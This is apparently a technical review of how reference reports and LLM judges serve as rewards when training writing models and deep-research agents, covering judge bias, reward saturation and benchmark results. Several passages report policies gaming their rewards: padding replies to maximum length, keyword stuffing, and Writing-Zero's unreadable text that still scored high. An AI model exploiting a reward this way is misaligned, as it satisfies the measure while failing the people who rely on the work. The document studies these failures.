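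Gemini was less consistent than the other judges. When Wu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, the winner changed in 6.3% of cases for GPT-5.5, 13.0% for DeepSeek and 15.3% for Gemini. In a smaller trial, Gemini reversed its readability verdict 20 times, each time choosing whichever report came first. For research reports, the evidence therefore suggests that position bias is a larger problem for a Gemini judge than bias toward its own family.

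### Which models share the family

Most of the experiments on short answers measure how a judge rates candidate answers from its own family. In training, the candidate is the rollout, so these results apply to a judge that shares a family with the policy. In RACE, the judge shares a family with the reference instead.

When only the judge and the reference are related, the favouritism should do little harm. *Writing-RL*, by Lei and colleagues, used this arrangement for some comparisons, with Qwen-Plus as both the judge and one of the models that wrote references. If the 6.7-point preference found by Awuni and colleagues carried over in full, a policy that writes as well as the reference would win about 43% of comparisons instead of 50%, which would barely affect the training signal. The larger risk is that the judge shares some of the reference's errors.

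A judge that shares a family with the policy can do more damage, but only if some rollouts are more familiar to it than others, because an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. None of these studies compared several answers from one model, so they don't show how much a judge's bonus varies between rollouts. Bonuses can also be uneven when the judge and policy start out unrelated, as when a Llama policy learns from a GPT judge and rollouts that happen to sound like GPT win more often.

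The policy, reference and judge are all related when a company trains its next model with its current one as judge and reference writer. RACE scores then look fair, because the judge's bonuses for the family's style nearly cancel. A rollout that deserves a 7 against a reference that deserves an 8 scores 46.7% without any bonus and 47.1% if both get an extra mark. But a rollout that departs from that style loses its extra mark and can score below a worse one that keeps it. Errors also do the most harm in this setup, because the policy is likely to make the same mistakes as the reference and the judge is least likely to detect them.

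### Judges from other families, and panels

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that is unrelated to both the reference and the policy. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this loses little accuracy, since with Gemini references, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with experts about as often as Gemini did. But an unrelated judge may not be more sensitive to differences in quality. Wu and colleagues ran RACE with GPT-5.5 as the judge and a Gemini reference on 119 reports they had deliberately improved, worsened or edited without changing the quality. RACE identified the direction of the change in 41.2% of cases, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. They didn't run it with a Gemini judge, so the low score could be due to the method rather than the choice of judge.

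Models from different companies may still be related. In Koyama and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other's captions, possibly because of shared training data. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording the probability the judge assigns to each text, as a warning sign. This requires access to the judge's probabilities, which open-weight models provide and many commercial models don't.

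A panel dilutes the favouritism of each member. If one judge in three adds a mark for its own family and the others don't, the average rises by a third of a mark. Koyama and colleagues combined five of their models and weighted them to match human ratings. The panel favoured its members' captions far less than each member favoured its own. For GPT-4o's captions, for example, the preference was 0.23 for the panel and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The panel agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on one test set and slightly worse on another.

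In Awuni and colleagues' data, 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel balanced across all four model families and one in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. K-Bench recommends leaving the models under test off the panel, or adding enough neutral judges to keep them from forming a majority. The equivalent in training is to keep judges from the policy's family in the minority.

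The panel of judges that agrees best with people may rely mostly on one model family. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues weighted their three judges to match human verdicts, Claude got 0.70, GPT 0.25 and Gemini 0.05. Chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.55 with those weights and 0.50 with equal ones, while two parents rating the same responses reached 0.52. The developer of a Claude policy would have reason to accept the lower agreement of equal weights, because they give Claude less influence over the verdict.

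Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using human ratings, where available, to estimate each judge's bonuses and subtract them from its scores. That could work on a leaderboard, where each report has a known author. It is of little use in training, because every rollout would get the same deduction and the differences in familiarity between rollouts would remain.

Panels also multiply the cost of judging. At Du and colleagues' prices, one RACE judgment each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet costs $0.64 in total. Over a run of 12,800 judgments, the panel would cost about $8,200, Gemini alone about $1,660 and o4-mini alone about $510. If a developer uses Gemini references and a policy unrelated to OpenAI's models, replacing a Gemini judge with o4-mini would remove the shared family and cut the cost by more than two thirds.

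## Training experiments that change the reference

One mistaken verdict from a judge has little effect, but a training run uses thousands of verdicts, and the policy adapts to whatever they reward. Measuring how much the choice of reference matters requires training models against different references and comparing the results. Several teams have done parts of this, but most trained models to write essays, stories or chat replies without searching the web, so their results apply only indirectly to research reports.

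### With a reference and without one

Lei and colleagues started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned to write from examples. They trained one copy with a judge that scored each text alone, and another with a reward for beating a text by Qwen-Plus on the same question. They tested the models on WritingBench, a set of more than 1,200 writing tasks on which a specially trained critic model scores each text against five criteria. The starting model scored 83.71. The copy trained without a reference reached 84.50, a gain of 0.8 points, and the copy trained with one reached 86.98, a gain of 3.3 points.

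Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, made the same comparison with Qwen3-8B as the policy and DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. They tried both PPO and GRPO. These are the WritingBench scores from both teams:

| Team and method | Before training | Judge sees no reference | Judge compares with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, PPO | 83.71 | 84.50 | 86.98 |
| Liu and colleagues, PPO | 71.84 | 73.42 | 78.42 |
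| Liu and colleagues, GRPO | 71.84 | 75.20 | 77.87 |

Scores from different teams aren't comparable. A 7-billion-parameter Writing-RL model scored 78.20 in tests by Liu and colleagues and 87.23 in tests by Lei and colleagues. Within each row, though, the reference improves the score. The improvement is smaller under GRPO, perhaps because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies the small differences between a lenient judge's scores.

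A reference can also make a reward harder to exploit. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chat companion to respond with empathy. In one experiment, the reward came from WorldPM, a model that scores replies. They had adapted it to their task with pairs of better and worse replies, and the better ones were usually longer. The policy's replies soon grew to the maximum length because longer replies scored higher.

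Comparing replies with a fixed, high-scoring reference delayed exploitation of the reward but did not prevent it. Exploitation began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was WorldPM's plain score, and after about 4,000 when it was the probability that the reply beats the reference.

The shape of the reward probably explains the delay. If the win probability follows the usual logistic curve, a reply that scores 2, 4 or 6 points above the reference wins with probability 0.88, 0.98 or 0.998, respectively. Under the plain score, every 2 extra points add 2 to the reward. Under the comparison, going from 2 to 4 points above the reference adds only 0.10, and going from 4 to 6 adds 0.015. This flattening leaves a strong policy with little useful signal, but it also limits the reward for padding. GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes part of the flattening, which may be one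 reason the padding still appeared.

The kind of judge mattered more than the reference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a judge that reasons in words before comparing the reply with the reference. With this judge, the reward rose steadily and the policy didn't pad its replies. But they tested this judge only with a reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reference contributed.

### Weak and strong references

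Lei and colleagues then kept the judge and the win-or-loss reward and changed only the source of the reference. Each run used one fixed reference per question, and in one run this was the best text available, whichever model had written it. They did not train separate models against references from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two most expensive sources.

| Source of the reference | WritingBench score | Change from the starting model |
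|---|---|---|
| The policy's own text before training | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| Best available text for each question | 82.51 | −1.20 |

Training against the weakest reference, the policy's own early texts, delivered about 94% of the largest gain and came within 0.18 points of the best result. That gap is small compared with the noise in the scores. When Lei and colleagues evaluated the model trained against Qwen-Plus three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.23, and a second training run would probably differ by more than that. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that weak references halt progress because the policy soon wins nearly every comparison and the reward saturates.

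The paper doesn't give win rates for these runs, so saturation may have come too late in training to matter, or the policy's unfavourable second position may have kept its win rate down.

The harm from the strongest references is much clearer. The model ended 1.2 points below where it started, a drop several times the variation between evaluations. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards being rare early in training, which they say destabilizes learning. But rare rewards alone would leave the policy roughly where it was. Accidental wins have more influence when real ones are rare, and they may have pushed the policy in arbitrary directions.

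Their choice of questions probably made this worse. They preferred questions on which the best outside text beat the starting policy's text by the widest margin, since those leave the most room to improve. The margin averaged 9.16 points on the chosen questions and 3.64 on the full set. This selection raised the final score from 85.91 to 86.98 when the reference came from Qwen-Plus. But in the run against the best available text, the policy faced the strongest references on the questions where it was furthest behind.

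A developer who trains a small model against a frontier product's reports is in a similar position, but strong references don't always do harm. For tasks that ask for a report, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each write one and kept the version that scored highest on a rubric. They too picked the questions with the widest gaps, but their 8-billion-parameter policy still gained 6.6 points on WritingBench.

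The two set-ups differ in ways that could explain the opposite outcomes. Liu and colleagues say only that the references for their creative tasks came with an existing dataset, and they may have been easier to beat. Their judge also received detailed criteria for every question, which may have made the rare wins it awarded more reliable. Neither paper reports win rates, so readers can't check whether the policy in *R2-Write* lost most of its comparisons.

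Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing mediocre references. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality and rated them from 1 to 5, and the main training run used those rated 3. To remove easy questions, they had the untrained policy answer each one several times and dropped it if the policy's answers consistently scored high against the reference. They didn't compare this with training on stronger or weaker references.

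All the scores in the four-way comparison come from WritingBench, where a model can score well with bad texts. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with a plain scoring model as the reward, and its answers became largely unreadable early in training. It still got 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, more than any other model they tested. On their own test, where the scores closely follow human judgments, it got 2.83, while their preferred model got 3.84. There is no sign that the models in *Writing-RL* degenerated like this, and human annotators preferred the final versions to the best models without reinforcement learning. But the annotators didn't read texts from the four runs in the table.

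### Replacing a beaten reference

If a weak reference saturates and a strong one gives too few wins, a developer can start with the weak one and move up. Lei and colleagues do this separately for each question:

1. Before training, they sort the question's five texts, four from outside models and one from the starting policy, from weakest to strongest. The critic model supplies the scores.
2. The policy writes a text, and the judge compares it with the current reference, which at first is the weakest.
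3. The training program updates the policy with the reward of 1, 0.5 or 0.
4. If the policy won, the next text in the list becomes the reference for that question. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same.

They compared this with training on the same material in no particular order, and with a static schedule that splits the questions into two sets by difficulty. The averages cover three writing benchmarks:

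| Schedule | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.71 | 70.24 | 92.56 | 82.17 |
| None | 86.51 | 71.47 | 92.26 | 83.41 |
| Static | 86.40 | 72.84 | 92.26 | 83.83 |
| A stronger reference after each win | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 | 84.49 |

The schedule adds 1.08 points to the average, nearly half of the total gain of 2.32. Those 1.08 points are about three times the variation between evaluations, though the paper appears to report only one trained model per schedule. More than half of the improvement comes from the creative writing test. On WritingBench, the scheduled run beats the run with fixed Qwen-Plus references by only 0.25 points, and it also trained on a second set of questions. A fixed reference of suitable strength may therefore work almost as well as a schedule, but a developer has to know in advance what strength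 is suitable.

The schedule probably works partly because it rarely uses the strongest references. A run of about 12,800 comparisons over 3,000 questions gives each question a little more than four comparisons. The policy has to win four comparisons on a question before that question's strongest text becomes the reference, so this happens only where the policy wins almost every time. In a longer run, more questions would reach the references that did harm in the fixed setting. The schedule also never returns to a weaker reference, so a single lucky verdict can move a question up to a reference that the policy may lose to in every later comparison. Returning to the weaker reference after several losses would be a simple remedy, but Lei and colleagues didn't try it.

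Jia and colleagues replace the reference in every round. The policy writes a group of texts for a question, 16 in their example, and the program picks one at random as the reference. A trained judge compares the others with it, and each gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. These values are the advantages, without the subtraction and division that GRPO uses.

A reference picked at random may be unusually good or bad, in which case nearly all the verdicts are the same and the program discards the group. With 16 texts, it does this when at least 13 get the same verdict. If the judge could rank the texts perfectly, this would happen whenever the reference was one of the best four or the worst three, or in about 44% of groups. The method avoids saturation but wastes many of the texts the model writes. The tournament of Yang and colleagues uses every group because it has no single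 reference.

Jia and colleagues considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference. They rejected the idea because the policy improves quickly, so that text soon becomes easy to beat, and beating it teaches the policy little. They also note that finding the best text in a group would require a second model that gives absolute scores, because their judge only compares pairs.

They give these reasons but didn't test them experimentally. The closest evidence is a run by Lei and colleagues that used the policy's own early texts as references and did almost as well as any other. That result is compatible with the reasons if what matters is how much the policy improves during training. Jia and colleagues began with a model that had no instruction training, and its score on their test rose from 1.23 to 3.84, so its early texts would soon have been useless as references. The policy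 in *Writing-RL* was already a competent writer and improved by only a few percent.

A developer can also raise the standard without any reference. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, argue that a fixed evaluator eventually stops putting pressure on an improving policy. Their method, SCORE, trains agents that search the web and write reports. One model both writes the reports and evaluates them. For each question it first chooses criteria and weights from a pool, and a separate program that isn't trained adjusts the available criteria and the required depth of checking as the policy improves. The reward for a report is:

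reward = validity × (1 + weighted sum of the scores on the criteria)

Because validity multiplies everything else, a polished report with poor validity can't score well. If validity and the criteria are each scored from 0 to 1, a report with a validity of 0.5 and an average of 0.8 on the criteria gets a total of 0.9, while one with a validity of 1 and an average of 0.4 gets 1.4.

The model also gets a reward for its choice of criteria, based on how closely the conclusions of several reports on the same question agree. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a measure of stability, not of correctness. An error that every report repeats counts as agreement, so this part of the reward can't detect it. SCORE removes the reference's errors from the reward and may delay saturation, but the judge and the policy are the same model, so they share all their blind spots. Zhu and colleagues report consistent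 improvements on deep research benchmarks.

### Rewarding the reference's style

In most of these projects, the reference's style reaches the policy as a side effect, if at all. Jiang and colleagues reward it on purpose, through the style checks in their formula. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,000 general instructions and then removed parts of the reward one at a time. The scores are averages over five tests of open-ended answers, on which the untrained model got 9.6:

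| Version of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Content and style, three references | 31.1 |
| Content and style, one reference | 30.7 |
| Content only | 28.3 |
| Style only | 18.1 |
| Content counted as the share of keywords present | 17.8 |

Content matters far more than style, but dropping the style reward still lowered the score by 2.8 points. Most of this loss came from the tests that use a judge model. The score fell from 23.7 to 19.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 35.3 to 28.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests where a judge compares the model's answer with another system's. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys explicit instructions, it fell only from 37.7 to 36.6.

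This pattern may arise because answers in the reference's style are better organized, which can raise a judge's score but not the result of a programmatic check. Or the judges may favor the style because it comes from a model in their own family. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, and GPT-4.1 mini was the judge on MT-Bench, where the score fell from 7.6 to 6.6 without the style reward. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the models with judges from another family, so the size of each effect is unknown.

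The last row of the table shows a risk of turning a reference into a checklist. When the reward only counted how many of the reference's keywords appeared in the answer, the policy wrote very long answers that contained as many keywords as possible. The full formula prevents this by penalizing repetition and changes of order. A checklist for research reports usually has no such penalty, and a longer report has more chances to meet each item.

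A policy can learn a lot from references that are used only to compute its reward. Jiang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning their models' answers were to the references, on a scale where 1 means identical. On 1,000 questions that weren't in the training data, the model trained only with rewards scored 0.78, while a model trained to copy the references word for word scored 0.76.

The quality of the reference writer also affects the trained model. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer, the score of the model trained to copy the references fell from 26.7 to 24.8, and the score of the model trained with rewards fell from 31.1 to 28.9. The losses are similar, so training with rewards seems to pass on a weaker writer's faults about as fully as copying does. Llama also wrote the keyword lists and style checks for the model trained with rewards, and worse checks may account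 for part of that model's loss.

Training with rewards produced better models than copying in both teams' experiments. When Lei and colleagues trained their writer to copy the references, its average over the three benchmarks fell slightly, from 82.17 to 82.00. Training it to beat the references raised the average to 84.49. Unlike copying, a reward for winning lets a model learn to write better than its references.

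### A judge from another family

Lei and colleagues also retrained their writer with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge instead of Qwen-Plus. Qwen-Plus is from the same model family as the policy and two of the five references, while DeepSeek-V3 shares a family only with the references from DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge during training | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
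| Qwen-Plus | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 | 84.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.87 | 72.66 | 92.36 | 84.30 |

The averages differ by 0.19 points, which is within the variation between evaluations. If the Qwen judge had given higher scores to texts that sound like Qwen, the policy trained with it might have learned to write texts that Qwen models score highly, at the expense of quality. It should then have scored especially well on WritingBench, where the critic also appears to be a Qwen model, but the policy trained with the DeepSeek judge scored higher there.

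Lei and colleagues also tested their models without a judge, using LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about very long documents. The writer scored 27.6 before training, 31.8 after training with Qwen-Plus as the judge, and 32.2 after training with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A judge's taste can't affect a multiple-choice score, so at least the gain in reading ability doesn't depend on a related judge. But these questions don't measure writing, and the writer could have learned a judge's favourite style without losing any reading ability.

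The experiment only partly tests family preference. The references stayed the same, so it doesn't show what happens when the judge and the reference come from one company and the policy from another, as in many research projects. It also measures only the quality of the finished model. If a judge steered the policy towards bulleted summaries without making the texts much better or worse, the scores wouldn't show it. Lei and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two trained writers' styles, which would show whether each had moved towards its judge's family.

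### Factual errors

None of these runs compares accurate references with inaccurate ones, so they don't test the most serious worry about model-written references. In *Writing-RL*, a third of the training questions ask for literary or creative texts. The judge's default instructions include accuracy as a criterion, but the judge has no sources to check against. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Llama's references may contain more errors than GPT-4o-mini's, but nobody counted the errors.

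*R2-Write* comes closest to research reports. For the report tasks, Liu and colleagues collected questions that people had put to deep research systems, ran a web search for each one and attached the results to the question. The policy writes a report from this material without doing any searching of its own. They then tested the models on DeepResearch Gym, a benchmark that measures what share of a question's key points a report covers and what share it contradicts. These are the results before and after training with a win-or-loss reward alone, for four starting models:

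| Starting model | Key points covered | Key points contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% → 64.2% | 2.88% → 2.84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% → 68.8% | 2.62% → 2.73% |
| Qwen3-8B, after copying a larger Qwen model | 66.4% → 68.9% | 2.48% → 2.70% |
| Qwen3-8B, after copying examples of self-correction | 70.1% → 71.6% | 2.33% → 2.24% |

Training raised coverage in all four cases, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Contradictions changed little, and rose in two cases. These changes are too small to show that training made the reports less accurate, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate either, even though the rubrics for the report tasks included a check that statements agree with the supplied material.

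A second reward in *R2-Write* did slightly better. It scores how the policy revises its own draft while thinking, by asking whether each problem it identifies is real, whether the planned correction is sensible and whether the final text carries it out. With this reward added, the last model in the table covered 72.5% of key points and contradicted 2.10%. The formula gives it a large influence:

reward = 0.25 × result against the reference + 0.75 × revision score

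The formula applies only if the policy wins or ties, and a loss gets 0. The revision score runs from −1 to 1, so a text that beats the reference after entirely bad revisions gets −0.5, less than a text that loses. The reference mainly determines which texts are eligible for the second reward. The reward keeps varying even when the policy wins every comparison, so it should saturate later than a plain win-or-loss reward.

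The set-up in *R2-Write* would also be good for finding errors that pass from the reference into the policy. The reference writers and the policy work from the same search results, so they are likely to copy the same mistakes. To test this, Liu and colleagues could change one fact in the attached material for each of a few hundred questions, have the frontier models write new references, and count how often the policy repeats the altered facts before and after training.

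## Research agents trained against frontier-model reports

Most of the policies in those experiments never searched the web. Agents that do are more expensive to train, and their developers rarely repeat a run to test a single change. Their technical reports still show how references work in a complete system. MindDR, a research agent that Li Auto runs as an online product, is one example.

### How MindDR earns its report reward

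MindDR divides the work among three agents. One splits the question into parts, several copies of another search the web for each part and write a sub-report, and the last one combines the sub-reports into the final report. The *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* describes four training stages: copying good examples, reinforcement learning for search, reinforcement learning for report writing, and a final stage that repairs remaining defects. Reference reports affect the reward only in the report-writing stage, which works like this:

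1. A strong model reads the training question and writes weighted criteria for it under RACE's four headings, using the template from DeepResearch Bench.
2. A strong model supplies a reference report on the question.
3. The policy gets the question, an outline and the material that the search agents collected, and writes its own report.
4. A scoring model marks both reports on every criterion.
5. The program adds the citation reward, which depends on the number of citations in the reference. It also deducts a penalty for each of three format faults: missing answer tags, broken Markdown and malformed citations.

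The paper's diagram assigns the first two jobs to "a frontier LLM such as Gemini 3.1 Pro", so Gemini may not have written every reference. The team took these references from the examples used in the copying stage, which several models had generated.

The team also made cheaper training questions that come without search material. For these, a strong model writes the reference with access to the scoring criteria, while the policy is given only the question. The reference is hard to beat on the criteria because the strong model had them, but it is an unreliable source of facts because both models write from memory.

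The main text's description of the scoring mentions only the policy's report and the criteria, but the prompt printed in the appendix contains the question, two articles and the criteria. The appendix explains that one article is the reference, though the prompt doesn't identify which one. The prompt also omits the search material and the cited pages, so the judge can compare the two reports but can't check either against its sources.

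The paper never names the scoring model, so outsiders can't tell whether it shares a family with the reference or, worse, with the policy.

The published criteria are broad. For a question about how the Chinese model DeepSeek triggered educational reform, they include whether the report lists concrete applications such as intelligent tutoring and whether it identifies problems such as data privacy. Insight has a weight of 0.44 and instruction-following only 0.10. Criteria like these contain no dates or figures, so a factual error in the reference would affect the reward only if the judge used the reference to check the rollout.

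### Results

The team tested its models on MindDR Bench, a set of 500 Chinese questions that users had asked Li Auto's assistant. The table below gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The last column converts each RACE score to a score out of ten, assuming the reference gets an 8.

| Stage | RACE score | Equivalent mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before report training | 43.32 | 6.1 |
| After report training with search material | 48.82 | 7.6 |
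| The same, with source-free questions added | 50.60 | 8.2 |
| Final system | 51.77 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1, for comparison | 49.65 | 7.9 |

Insight improved most, from 37.93 to 50.96 once the team had added the source-free questions. Instruction-following rose only from 46.96 to 49.67. This difference fits the weights in the sample criteria, though the team publishes only one example.

The paper's abstract reports final scores of 52.5 on DeepResearch Bench and 51.8 on MindDR Bench. A later table on the final training stage lists 51.77 under the heading "DeepResearch Bench", but that is almost certainly the MindDR Bench score, because both it and the table's rate of wrongly dated predictions match the MindDR Bench results to the second decimal.

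The abstract also combines results from two models. Most of its search scores come from a 30-billion-parameter *mixture of experts*, a model that activates only part of its network for each word. That model reached a RACE score of only 44.05 after report training. The 32-billion-parameter model writes much better reports but scores lower on four of the five search tests.

### Scoring higher than the teacher

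MindDR's lead over Gemini 3.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test suits MindDR. Its training reward uses the same four headings, criteria template and side-by-side marking as RACE. MindDR spent a whole training stage training for this kind of test, and Gemini didn't. The test questions also come from the same user logs as some of the training questions, and the paper doesn't specify whether the team kept the 500 test questions out of training.

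The scale depends on the reference. Scoring above 50 on DeepResearch Bench means beating a Gemini report from April 2025, according to one judge. For MindDR Bench, the team doesn't name the reference writer or the judge. It also reports no repeated runs, so how much the scores vary by chance is unknown.

The score of 52.5 on DeepResearch Bench removes one of these doubts, since outside experts wrote those questions. The result also looks better against the highest score RACE allows, which is 55.6 if the reference gets an 8. The final system covers about a third of the distance from 50 to that maximum on MindDR Bench, and nearly half on DeepResearch Bench. Its 2.1-point lead over Gemini 3.1 is worth about 0.7 marks out of ten. A policy can evidently become better than its references, as Lei and colleagues also found with their writer.

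However, the references don't deserve all the credit. Training on questions with search material left the policy below Gemini 3.1, and it moved ahead only when the team added the source-free questions. Another 1.2 points came from the final stage, which has no reference report. There the policy trains on its own best reports, which other models and a set of rules have selected. (The table for the final stage starts from 50.06, not 50.60, perhaps because someone transposed two digits. Counted from 50.06, the final stage added 1.7 points.)

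### What the reward missed

Report training raised the share of table errors in the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.41% to 2.70%, although the format penalty covers broken tables. The paper doesn't explain the increase. One possible cause is that the trained model uses more tables, since the team's instructions ask for them wherever a section lists facts.

Report training also weakened web-search ability, mainly with GRPO, so the damage comes from the update method rather than the reference. The same model searches and writes, but the report stage rewards only writing, which leaves its search skills unprotected. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure facts on the Chinese web, the mixture-of-experts model scored 47.1% before report training. It then scored 29.1% with GRPO, 43.3% with DAPO and 45.7% with GSPO, an algorithm that limits changes to a whole output instead of to single words.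 The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 35.7% to 28.6% with GRPO but scored 35.6% with DAPO.

The most informative defect is what the team calls a temporal error, in which a report predicts something for a date that has already passed without attributing the forecast to anyone. For example, a report written in 2026 might state that a market "will reach" a certain size by 2025. A program looks for sentences that combine a past date with the future tense, and a model then checks whether the surrounding text names a forecaster. The error rate was 6.2% after report training, compared with 10.2% for Gemini.

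A side-by-side judge can easily miss this mistake, because the reference often makes it too, and then the two reports don't differ on it. The policy made the mistake less often than Gemini, so it doesn't seem to have simply copied Gemini. But the team doesn't give the policy's rate before report training, so the reward may have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

The final stage shows that RACE barely responds to such defects. The team first used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, with 1,800 examples about dates and 2,800 about tables. Temporal errors fell from 6.2% to 2.0% and table errors from 2.70% to 1.22%, but the RACE score only went from 50.06 to 50.07. A reward built on RACE would therefore have given the policy almost no credit for fixing either problem. Training the model on 4,300 of its own best reports then cut problems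 with expression and logic from 1.8% to 0.3% and did raise the RACE score.

The final system's RACE score is 7.4 points higher than that of the company's previous version, but its citation accuracy is slightly lower, at 80.25% compared with 82.14%.

### Agents whose judge sees no reference report

Other developers train research agents without showing the judge a reference report, although all of them use other models somewhere in the process.

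*AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to MindDR. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a report in small steps and decides after each draft whether a section needs more detail. One training stage rewards single steps, many of them by comparison with a larger teacher, Qwen3-235B. The model earns more reward if its searches find the teacher's documents, if it cites the same sources and if it stops at the right moment. When it writes an outline, the judge is also given a reference outline that counts as a perfect 5.

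The team corrected the teacher's stopping decisions before using them. It made the teacher keep expanding each report up to 12 times, scored every draft, and took the best draft as the stopping point. Copying the corrected examples gave a RACE score of 46.73, compared with 45.80 for the uncorrected ones.

In the next stage, the team dropped the reference so that the policy could become better than its teacher, and the judge scored the whole report against model-written criteria. The RACE score rose from 46.73 to 48.81 in the stage with references and to 50.11 in the stage without them. The teacher scores 50.72 when it uses the same writing method, so the policy got close but didn't pass it.

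*O-Researcher* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) uses a simpler reward. A judge reads the question and the report and scores the report on the four RACE headings, with extra rewards for a reasonable number of searches and correct formatting. Training needs scores that differ enough within a group, so before reinforcement learning the OPPO team had the model answer each question eight times and dropped the question if all the answers scored high or all scored low.

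This reward raised the RACE score of a 72-billion-parameter model from 46.24 to 48.48. The reports grew steadily longer during training. The team reads this as a sign of more detailed research, and the model did visit more pages, but a judge with nothing to compare a report with may also favour length. Citation accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 32.0%, still below the 44.3% measured before any training.

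In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (StepFun, 2025), a strong model writes a task summary and its criteria together, then writes the user's question to fit them. If any criterion's role changes along the way, such as from an explicit demand to an implied one, the team discards the whole example. This avoids criteria that go beyond the question. The team describes no web search at this step, so the criteria may depend largely on the model's memory.

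StepFun trained its own judge on a stronger model's verdicts to save money. It also removed partial scores, because judges disagreed most with one another, and with human experts, on whether a report "partially satisfied" a criterion. A partly met requirement now earns nothing, and a partial fault counts in full. This makes the reward more consistent but coarser.

*DR Tulu* changes its criteria during training. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria from the results of a web search on the question. At every training step, it then reads the whole group of rollouts, including their searches, and adds new criteria. Some reward a useful finding that only some rollouts contain, and others penalize undesirable behavior, such as inserting irrelevant Python code into a literature survey. The program deletes any new criterion on which all rollouts score the same and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

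This counters saturation because the criteria adapt to the policy as it improves. It also lets a new finding earn a reward when no reference contains it. However, a criterion that the judge applies erratically also produces a wide spread, so the program may keep noisy criteria along with useful ones.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) first have a model build a tree of evidence with about 55 nodes. The model splits a broad topic into narrower questions and attaches documents that answer each one. It then uses the tree to write the training question and about seven criteria. GPT-5.1 checks that the documents support the criteria, which are made without using any report.

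| Agent | What the judge gets besides the rollout and the question | Who wrote it | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDR | Full reference report and criteria | A frontier model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not named |
| AgentCPM-Report, single steps | For some steps, the teacher's version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-72B, or a program |
| AgentCPM-Report, whole reports | Criteria | An unnamed large model | Qwen3-32B |
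| O-Researcher | Criteria under four headings | Not specified | Not named |
| Step-DeepResearch | Criteria | An unnamed strong model | StepFun's own model |
| DR Tulu | Criteria that change during training | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| DeepRubric | Criteria from an evidence tree | DeepSeek-V3.2, revised by GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-35B |

MindDR is the only agent in the table whose judge reads a frontier model's full report. The most similar methods are *R2-Write*, whose policy doesn't search, and the method of Mei and colleagues, which turns a frontier model's findings into a checklist.

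Dropping the reference report doesn't remove the risk that a judge favors text resembling its own model family's. DR Tulu's policy is a Qwen model that first learned to do research by imitating 16,000 examples from GPT-5. A GPT model then judges its output, so the rollouts that sound most like GPT may still have an advantage.

### What a missing control run would show

MindDR compares its model before and after report training. That training added a judge, criteria, a reference, a citation reward, a format penalty and many more hours of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 5.5-point gain came from the reference. Adding the source-free questions has the same problem, because it changed the amount of data, the material the policy works from and what the reference writer knew about the criteria.

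The other agents made gains of about this size without a reference report. On DeepResearch Bench, reinforcement learning raised the RACE score from 38.0 to 43.6 for DeepRubric and from 39.0 to 43.4 for DR Tulu. Both are smaller models that started from lower scores, so the comparison doesn't show that references are useless. In the writing experiments of Lei and Liu and their colleagues, 44% to 76% of the gain disappeared when the judge saw no reference. The same share of MindDR's gain would be 2.4 to 4.2 points, but nobody has tested whether these percentages hold for agents that search.

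The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows what a proper control looks like. They kept the training questions, the search tools, the other rewards and the number of training steps the same, and changed only how the criteria were made. These are the average scores over three research benchmarks after 75 steps:

| Source of the criteria | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
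| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| A model's memory | 64.8 |
| Search results for the finished question | 63.3 |

Criteria based on a quick search did worse than criteria from memory. A comparison of finished systems would not have shown this. The choice of reviser made almost no difference, so the result doesn't depend on access to GPT-5.1. The gaps are a few points at most, and each row appears to come from one training run, so the order of the lower rows is less certain than the evidence tree's lead.

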